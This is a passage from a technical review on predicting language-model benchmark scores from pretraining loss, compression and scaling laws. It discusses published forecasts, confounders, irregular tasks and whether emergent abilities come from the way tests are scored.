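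The tests, the training and the scale all changed together, so it is hard to say what restored the relation. Format annealing may also have taught some models more than a format. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially code repair, and for SQL, the database query language. It failed altogether on one multilingual benchmark, partly because some Qwen models added long stretches of repetitive or meaningless text after their answers. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

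The earlier code results don't support a logarithmic law either. Falcon-7B, Qwen-7B and CodeLlama-34B are almost evenly spaced in compression, at 0.393, 0.309 and 0.226 bits per character, and average 8.5%, 26.9% and 46.5% on the three Python tests. A straight line through the first two predicts about 45% for the third, while a logarithmic curve predicts about 84%. The shape probably depends on how difficult the tests are for the models in the sample, and neither shape can continue forever, because scores can't go above 100%.

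An invented test shows how a short range can mislead. Suppose that guessing gives 25% and that the true relation between the score and b, the bits per byte, is an S-shaped curve:

score = 25 + 70 / (1 + e^((b − 0.60) / 0.03)).

One forecaster fits a straight line relating compression to test scores, using nine models evenly spaced between 0.58 and 0.62 bits per byte. Another fits a line using only two weaker models, at 0.70 and 0.75.

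| Bits per byte | True score | Line from models at 0.58–0.62 | Line from models at 0.70 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25.5 | −25.2 | 25.5 |
| 0.70 | 27.4 | 3.2 | 27.4 |
| 0.65 | 36.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| 0.60 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 31.3 |
| 0.55 | 83.9 | 88.4 | 33.2 |
| 0.50 | 92.6 | 116.8 | 35.2 |

The first forecaster's line fits all nine models to within about 0.1 points, with a correlation of almost −1, but it predicts a score below zero at one end and above 100% at the other. The second forecaster sees almost no progress and predicts 31% at a loss where the true score is 60%. Neither could have detected the problem from the quality of the fit.

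The relation is also not linear in Huang and colleagues' results for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Without the Qwen models, scores rise only from 1.0% to 6.6% as compression of mathematics papers improves from 0.541 to 0.456 bits per character, then reach 23.7% at 0.394, the figure for Mixtral 8x7B. A line fitted to the nine models at 0.456 and above predicts about 11% for Mixtral, less than half its actual score. The correlation over all the models is still −0.899, so a strong correlation alone does not show that a relation is linear.

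### What else could explain the correlation

Good compression and high test scores might have a common cause, such as model size, since larger models tend to do better at both. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the compression of 80 models using only their parameter counts, and it accounted for 91.5% of the variation. On that curve, the code length falls from about 0.57 bits per byte at 7 billion parameters to about 0.50 at 70 billion.

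Size alone can't explain the correlation, however. Among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters in the study by Huang and colleagues, web-page compression and knowledge scores still have a correlation of −0.81. Without Mistral-7B, which leads on both measures, the correlation weakens to −0.67. Better training data and later release dates may explain much of the remaining correlation. Llama-2-7B, for example, is the same size as its predecessor but was released later and trained on more text. It uses 0.017 fewer bits per character and scores 1.7 points higher.

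Loss can forecast test scores without causing them, as long as their common cause keeps affecting both in the same way. If developers keep improving models through size and better data, loss will remain a useful indicator. The forecast may fail if they reduce loss in other ways. For example, a developer could add many more web pages like those in the test corpus, which would improve web-page compression without making the model any better at mathematics.

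Training on benchmark-like tasks raises test scores while barely changing compression. Meta's Llama-1-30B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B compress Python almost equally well, at 0.321 and 0.316 bits per character, but average 21.1% and 32.0% on the coding tests. Huang and colleagues think DeepSeek's models had private training data resembling two of the three tests, though they had no reliable way to check. Such training mostly weakens the correlation, because it lifts models' scores above what their compression predicts by varying amounts. It could create a correlation only if the developers who do the most of it also build the models that compress best, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

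Shared vocabulary is a less obvious explanation. If a model's training data uses words in about the same proportions as a benchmark, the model may find the right answers more probable for that reason alone. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this with unigram cross-entropy, which ignores word order:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ_w Q(w) log₂ P(w).

Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of all words in the training corpus. The result is the average number of bits per word needed to encode the benchmark with a code designed for the corpus. Calculating it doesn't require running a language model.

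Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on different corpora with the same procedure. For 3.36-billion-parameter models trained on three corpora, ranking the corpora by the measure gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on all eight benchmarks. To test the effect directly, they selected documents from one corpus by how closely the vocabulary matched that of seven target tests. Models trained on closer matches scored higher on those tests, by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in unigram cross-entropy. Training on the best-matching fifth of the documents raised scores by about 4 points over a random selection. Scores on four other tests showed no such trend. Leaked test questions were not the main reason for the gain, since most of it remained after Kim and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with the tests.

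This experiment gives good evidence that vocabulary affects scores, and the same overlap could improve compression if the compression text resembles the benchmark. But the 4-point effect is small compared with the 15-point range of the knowledge averages in the compression study. Overlap also can't explain the gains from size, because a larger model trained on the same corpus learns from the same word frequencies. Ranking corpora by unigram cross-entropy also gave the wrong order for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

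The scoring method gives another reason for doubt. Kim and colleagues studied tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, where vocabulary should matter most. Huang and colleagues scored HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Math this way, with correlations of −0.88 to −0.92. The other eight benchmarks require the model to write its own answer, and their correlations are at least as strong, at −0.90 to −0.95.

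### Training on the same data

Controlled training removes many of these alternative explanations. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They used 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, to evaluate copies of the models saved at various points during training. Each question came after two worked examples.

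Small and large OPT models with the same perplexity had about the same average accuracy. Larger models did better when trained on the same number of tokens, and smaller models did better with equal training compute, apart from the very smallest. Only perplexity put models of different sizes on a single curve. So if the training data are the same, a given loss seems to lead to about the same average score whether a developer reaches it with a larger model or with longer training.

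The average hid differences between tasks. Xia and colleagues looked separately at 12 tasks with gradual gains and six with sudden ones. Accuracy on the six rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, or 3 bits per token. The rise was sudden because accuracy improves only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones. As models improve, they give higher probability to both right and wrong answers, because both are fluent text on the subject of the question. A model might raise the probability of a right answer from 1% to 4% and still fail if a wrong answer rises from 2% to 5%.

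These results come from one family of models and from multiple-choice questions. Xia and colleagues warn that the relation may be less clear for models with different data or designs. Even within the family, models with equal perplexity could make different predictions. Xia and colleagues constructed texts to which the small models assigned a higher probability than the large ones did, including grammatical sentences with an unlikely meaning, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great."

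Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the data and the design separately, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the right answers to test questions. The two losses followed a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where each E is the lowest loss that the training data allow on that material, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the size of the model, its context length or the settings of the training procedure hardly moved the curve. A different tokenizer usually moved it only a little. Even replacing Llama, a transformer (the standard design), with Mamba, a recurrent model, had little effect. A different training corpus moved the curve a long way.

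The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a more general one, and the Pile is a mixture of sources such as books, papers and code.

| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
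| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on right answers differ by 0.74. The Pile models predict general text best but do much worse than the FineWeb-Edu models on the tests. Most of these models are small. The results also concern loss, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. For example, one Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, though its loss on the right answers followed the curve. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy also depends on the wrong answers, and this loss is measured only on the right ones.

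Models from nine developers fell close to one line despite the influence of training data, probably because large developers all train on broad mixtures of web pages, books and code, which differ less from one another than C4 does from FineWeb-Edu. Matching the compression text to the tests would also keep models near the line, because a model trained on a lot of mathematics both compresses mathematics papers better and scores higher on mathematics tests. A model trained on a very different kind of data, such as text written mostly by other models, could fall off the line without this being detectable from its loss.

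### Equal loss and unequal ability

Models trained on the same data can reach the same loss and still differ in downstream performance. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) created simplified languages for which they could calculate the true probability of every token, and so knew the lowest possible loss. They trained models to predict a masked token from the text on both sides of it. They then tested how well a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activations, could recover hidden features of the sentence, such as its grammatical structure.

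Liu and colleagues found that larger models scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points higher than smaller ones on the three languages, at nearly the same loss. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss stopped falling. In another experiment, they trained a model with an added objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for a normal model, but it scored 42.3% on one task where the normal model scored 49.2%. A lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss of 3.196, scored 39.7%.

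Liu and colleagues' explanation is that many different settings of a model's parameters can give the same predictions, and ordinary training tends to find the flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. A larger model has more settings available and can reach a flatter one. Flatter models did better in their experiments. They prove, under certain assumptions, that training favours flatter settings once the loss is at its minimum, but they prove the link between flatness and usefulness only for a toy language of brackets.

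Liu and colleagues trained a new classifier before testing, which matters for forecasting. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every text must give identical answers when asked a question directly, so the differences in the study lie in what further training can draw out of a model. Those differences would matter more for post-trained models than for base models. The models in the study were also very close to the lowest possible loss. Today's large models may be further from it on real text, and the effect may be much smaller there.

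### Weighting the tokens that matter

Much of the remaining mismatch between compression and test scores may come from averaging loss over all tokens. Suppose a worked solution has ten tokens, of which nine are routine and one is the result of the calculation. Model A has a loss of 1.0 on every token. Model B has a loss of 0.8 on the routine tokens and 2.8 on the result. Both average 1.0, but A is much more likely to get the result right.

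Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, replace the plain average with a weighted one:

C = −(1/N) Σ w_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

N is the number of characters in the text, and w_i is the weight of token i. The list of weights is the capability salience vector. An S-shaped curve then converts C into a predicted score, starting from the score that guessing would give:

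score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(C − β))).

Here γ is the guessing score, and α and β set the steepness and position of the curve.

A small language model reads the text, and a layer added to it gives each token a weight. Ge and colleagues compute C for many models whose benchmark scores they know, fit α and β, and then adjust the added layer to reduce the error in the predicted scores. They repeat these steps until the error stops falling. In a worked solution to a puzzle about people exchanging coloured balls, the method gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of the exchanges.

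Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on smaller models, using 550 examples drawn mostly from the benchmarks, and then predicted the scores of larger models. The table shows their squared errors converted to typical errors in percentage points. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and C-Eval and CMMLU consist of exam questions in Chinese.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on right answers only |
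|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting greatly reduced the error on five of the six benchmarks. Loss on the right answers alone did worst on all six. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this measure to compare models trained on known data, but these results suggest it is a poor guide for comparing models from different developers.

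The errors for plain loss are also far larger than the 2 to 7 points in the compression study. One reason is that Ge and colleagues included post-trained chat models. Another is probably the test format. Llama-2-7B scores 29.3% on HellaSwag in Ge and colleagues' evaluation, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 76.0% in Huang and colleagues'. The weights may therefore partly reflect which models can handle a particular format.

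In a second test, Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same data. The weighted loss predicted scores during training to within about one point. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had fitted the weights partly to early checkpoints from both series.

The method fits its weights using differences in models' scores, so it can't identify which tokens matter for a task on which every available model is at chance. It can therefore improve a forecast only for an ability that some models already have.

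## Forecasting a larger model's scores from smaller models

Developers can't measure a larger model's loss before training it, so they usually forecast its test scores with two fits. The first uses small models, which are cheap to train, to relate pretraining loss to model size and the amount of training data. The second relates test scores to loss. Developers use the first fit to predict the larger model's loss from its planned size and amount of data, then use the second to predict its scores from that loss.

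One team trains all the models on the same data with the same tokenizer, which avoids many of the differences that make models from different developers hard to compare. Forecasting is still difficult, mainly because the planned model may use hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as the small ones.

### The two fits

The usual formula for the loss fit is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that the forecaster estimates from the small models. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The next two terms are the additional loss from limited parameters and from limited data.

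Suppose E is 1.8 nats per token, α and β are both 0.3, and each of the other two terms is 0.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The model's loss is then 2.6. Ten times as many parameters would halve the size term, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and bring the loss to 2.4. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold would bring it to 2.2, and doing so again would bring it to 2.0. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so each tenfold increase in both multiplies the compute by 100.

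Developers often train a small model on far more data than would minimise its loss for the compute spent, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the formula to cover this practice. With C for compute and M for the number of tokens per parameter, and assuming that α and β are equal, it becomes

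L(C, M) = E + (a M^η + b M^(−η)) C^(−η), where η = α/2.

Changing M, the ratio of data to model size, raises or lowers the whole curve but does not change the exponent on compute. A forecaster can therefore combine models with different values of M in one fit.

For the score fit, Gadre and colleagues used an exponential curve,

error rate = ε − k e^(−γL),

in which the share of wrong answers falls faster and faster as loss improves. Other teams prefer an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve,

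accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where b is the score from guessing, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. The exponential resembles the lower half of the S-curve and never levels off, so it suits tests on which the larger model will still be far from the ceiling.

L can be the loss on general text or the loss on a test's correct answers, which is often called task loss. As the previous section explained, task loss is a poor way to compare models from different developers, but that matters less when the models share their training data.

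### Four early forecasts

Two forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve to models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute and made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results. The other was for HumanEval, the test of writing Python functions, and used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It skipped loss and related the scores to compute directly:

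average of −ln(pass rate) = α C^(−k).

A pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Its logarithm is impossible to estimate when every attempt fails, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. They were very accurate for the group it charted and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

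Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They then forecast the results of two of their larger runs, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Their loss forecasts were off by 0.7% for both models. For scores, they forecast the average error rate over 17 tasks and were off by 3.6% for the smaller model and 0.05% for the larger. These are relative errors, so a 3.6% miss on a 40% error rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. The score forecasts needed small models trained with more compute than the loss forecasts did. When they left the small model that used the most compute out of the score fit, the error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

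Meta forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the loss fit used models trained with up to 10²² operations, while the 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8·10²⁵. The score fit also included Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small ones, so only the loss fit had to extrapolate across the full gap in compute.

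At the Allen Institute for AI, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast scores on individual tasks using little compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, they trained 16 small models (the "ladder"), with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight multiple-choice tests. On four of the tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, with relative errors of about 17%.

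| Forecast | Quantity | Target's compute, as a multiple of the small models' | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss on code | At least 10,000 | "High accuracy", no figure |
| GPT-4 | Most HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 | "Very accurate" on one group, no figure |
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | About 300 | 0.7% |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error rate, 17 tasks | About 20 | 0.05% and 3.6% |
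| Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge | 3,800 | Slightly too low, no figure |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight tests, one by one | About 30 and 75 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |

The multiples for GPT-4 and Llama 3 compare the target with the largest of the small models, and the others compare it with all the small models together. The developers published no error figures for the forecasts over the longest distances, so it is hard to tell how quickly accuracy declines with distance.

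### How errors grow

A small error in the loss can become a large error in the score. Take an invented test with four options per question, on which

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(30(L − 0.80))),

with L in bits per byte. Suppose the forecaster knows this curve exactly but may be wrong about the loss by 0.02.

| Forecast loss | Forecast score | If the true loss is 0.02 higher | If it is 0.02 lower |
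|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 26.5 |
| 0.90 | 28.6 | 27.0 | 31.2 |
| 0.85 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 46.7 |
| 0.80 | 62.5 | 51.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.70 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 98.0 |

The same error moves the forecast by about half a point at a loss of 0.95 and by about 11 points at 0.80, where the curve is steepest. At 0.80, an error of 0.7%, like that of Gadre and colleagues, would move the forecast by about 3 points. An error of 5.2%, the average in the ladder's task-loss forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model, would move it by about 21. The actual score forecasts for that model were off by only 3.8 points on average, probably because most real curves are less steep.

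The forecaster doesn't know the curve either, and scores from small models can leave it almost undetermined. Changing the steepness in the example from 30 to 20 and the midpoint from 0.80 to 0.75 shifts the predicted score by at most about half a point at any loss of 0.90 or more. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 26% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the forecaster could not tell the two curves apart using small models in that range. At a loss of 0.80, however, the original curve predicts 62.5% and the new one 45.2%.

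Meta used Llama 2 models, and Gadre and colleagues included a model trained with more compute in their score fit. The added models address this problem by providing points further along the curve. Bhagia and colleagues had no such models, so they added an artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score to keep the fit from going badly wrong on tests that the small models could hardly do.

The errors of the two fits can add up or cancel. On ARC-Challenge, the ladder's loss fit was off by 7.0%. The score fit was off by 7.6% when Bhagia and colleagues gave it the true loss, and the full forecast was off by 16.9%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the corresponding errors of the two fits were 11.4% and 4.3%, but the full forecast was off by only 1.8%. An accurate forecast can therefore be luck, and forecasters should publish the errors of both fits.

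Bhagia and colleagues suggest a warning sign that can be checked before the large run. For ten tasks, they measured how much a small model's loss fluctuated over its last ten saved copies and compared this with the error of the score fit. The correlation was 0.82, but most of it comes from WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuations and the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.33, so the sign seems useful mainly for spotting very noisy tasks.

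### Tasks without a smooth curve

All of this assumes that scores improve smoothly with loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked the assumption on the 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had published results. Only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably, meaning that a simple transformation of the loss put the scores close to a straight line. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

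- inverse, where scores fall as loss improves
- non-monotonic, where scores change direction along the way
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely around the trend
- trendless, where loss and score have no visible relation
- breakthrough, where scores stay flat and then rise steeply, as on an S-curve.

The 39% doesn't estimate how often forecasts for leading models would succeed, because the models tested had at most 6.9 billion parameters and many of the 46 tasks were too hard for most of them. To avoid this problem, Gadre and colleagues chose 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. An S-curve could also describe the breakthrough tasks once some models had reached the steep part. The next section discusses whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring.

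A downward trend can also reverse. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, scores had fallen as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Details of the experiment can change which scaling pattern a task shows. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. CommonsenseQA scores were non-monotonic in one team's results and followed a clean curve in the other's, though the teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other things. BoolQ looked trendless in one team's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the other team's results, which covered a wider range.

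The choice of held-out text matters too, particularly when a developer uses these curves to choose training data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4's web pages, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on computer code, even though the test scores were the same in both comparisons. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, which lowers those models' loss on code without helping them much in conversation. So the curves can't show which training data are better unless the held-out text favours neither dataset, and it is hard to know whether it does.

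### Averages

One response to these results is to forecast an average over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues' forecasting errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models show how much averaging helps. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
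|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If the forecasts for 17 tasks had independent errors of 5 points each, their average would typically be off by only about 1.2 points. But an error in the forecast loss shifts all the task forecasts in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. The average is a reasonable target for judging whether a training run will be worth its cost. It is much less useful for predicting one particular ability, which could be far from its forecast even if the average was exactly right.

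### From compute straight to scores

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the detour through loss is itself a source of error. Their law relates scores directly to compute, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters:

−ln Q = A / C^α.

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The law resembles OpenAI's law for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging logarithms over problems. It produces an S-shaped curve with only two fitted constants. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 4%, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the score to about 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%.

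Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6·10²¹ operations and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average and two versions of the two-fit method by 4.4 and 4.7. A more flexible direct formula fitted the small models better than the simple law but forecast the large ones slightly worse, with an average error of 2.0 points, so a close fit to the small models is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

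This is good evidence for the direct law over short distances. Bhagia and colleagues also tried to forecast scores directly from model size and data, and their forecasts were off by more than 30 points on average. They used a different formula and forecast over a much longer distance, and it isn't clear which of these explains the failure. The direct law also can't be used for an ability that no small model shows, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

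### Learned predictors

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores over the first fifth of its training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and predicts the later scores. Its predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to loss, even though the S-curves used the true later loss. The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the network was trained on models with at most 1 billion.

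Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement to switching to a network that extends each run's own earlier scores, and the rest to the individual token probabilities. Giving the network the average probability instead did not improve the forecasts. So average loss may add little to a forecast once early scores on a task are available. But the network needs a run that has already begun, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start one. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, where the model chooses among given answers.

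Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, kept simple curves but replaced the loss with measures taken from expert solutions to a task. They ran these solutions through a model and recorded, for example, whether each of the expert's tokens was among the model's top five predictions. They then averaged each measure over the tokens, giving more weight to tokens that were rare or that the model was uncertain about. The averages changed smoothly during training, and forecasts based on them had about half the error of the alternatives over an 18-fold increase in compute. Like the capability salience vector, this method concentrates on the tokens that matter for the task. A model's probabilities on a written solution can improve before it can solve the task itself, which is an advantage when its scores are still close to chance.

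### Tuning the small models

Some failed forecasts may come from badly trained small models. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the parameters). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how many combinations of these settings a forecaster has to try. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

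| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | No reliable fit |
| 64 | Clear law, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need an extensive search because fewer settings suit them. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who tries only a few settings at each size will tend to get large models close to their best loss but small models further from theirs, which distorts the curve. The search is feasible because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

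Even with tuning, forecasts far beyond the data remain unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. This could even change which of two model designs looked better at larger scales. The study also concerns the loss fit, while the irregular tasks in the 2025 study are a problem for the score fit. Better tuning might make some of those tasks more regular by reducing noise, but it gives no reason to expect that an inverse or breakthrough task will become predictable.

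### Checking a published forecast

A reader can judge most forecasts of this kind by asking the following questions.

- When did the forecaster record the prediction? OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 was finished. Someone who already has the large model's results can pick the method that happens to match them. Bhagia and colleagues openly compare several, and using loss on general web text instead of task loss would have cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% for the smaller target.
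- How much more compute did the target use than the largest model in each fit? The answer can differ between the loss fit and the score fit, as it did for Llama 3.
- What was the best score among the small models? If it was within a few points of guessing, the steep part of the curve is mostly an assumption.
- Is the error in points, and for each task? A small relative error in an average can hide large errors on single tests.
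- Does the method beat a trivial guess? In Hu and colleagues' results for MMLU, the S-curves were off by 3.6 points, and always predicting the average score from earlier models was off by 3.9.
- How many questions does the test have? With 500 questions, as in OpenBookQA, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a forecast that comes much closer than that was partly lucky.
- Did the small and large models have the same training data, tokenizer, prompts and number of answer options, and how thoroughly did the developer tune the small ones?
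- Is there a range as well as a single number, and has anyone checked it? Hu and colleagues' 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Most of the other forecasts in this section came without a tested range.
- Does the forecast concern the base model or the post-trained model that people will use? The fits described here are mostly for base models.

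## Judging whether a sudden gain is real

When a score jumps from chance to 60% between one model and the next, the ability may have arrived suddenly, or the test may have made a steady improvement look sudden. If the improvement was steady, the older models already showed signs of it, and a forecaster with a better measurement of those models might have predicted the new score.

The best-known cases of sudden gains come from models of 2020 to 2022. Wei and colleagues report that, on MMLU, versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while versions trained with 3·10²³ to 5·10²³ operations scored far above chance. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully, the smaller Gopher models were at chance and the largest, with 280 billion parameters, was more than 20% above chance. *Emergent Abilities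 in Large Language Models* cites an example from Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues note that on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, but PaLM beat chance with only 62 billion. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

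The jump in addition scores looks less abrupt when the scores are converted to success rates per digit. Suppose every answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently of the others. The three models' success rates per digit would then be 22%, 43% and 93%. The models are also unevenly spaced in size, since the second has twice as many parameters as the first and the third has 13 times as many as the second. Per tenfold increase in parameters, success on a single digit rose by about 64 percentage points between the first two models and 44 between the last two, so it improved somewhat more slowly over the range that contains the jump.

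### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument. They assume that a model's loss per token on the answers falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero.

The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−L). If the answer has K tokens and the scorer accepts it only when all of them are right, accuracy is about

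e^(−K·L(N)).

This treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that assumption is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves. When K is large, accuracy stays near zero while L falls a long way, and then accuracy climbs steeply. A score that counts wrong tokens changes by about the same amount for each equal improvement in the success rate per token.

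The same arithmetic applies to steps in a longer task. The table shows a task of 20 steps that fails if any step fails.

| Success per step | Loss per step (bits) | Steps right, on average | Whole task done | Chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.51 | 14 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.32 | 16 | 1% | 31% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 18 | 12% | Almost none |
| 95% | 0.07 | 19 | 36% | Almost none |
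| 99% | 0.01 | 19.8 | 82% | Almost none |

The last column shows that using too few test questions can also make a gain look sudden. A model that gets 70% of steps right will usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks, and so will one that gets 30% right. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few questions as a cause of apparent emergence, along with too few large models, which leaves no points on the steep part of the curve.

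They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer, the improvement was gradual. When they used many more test questions, every model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

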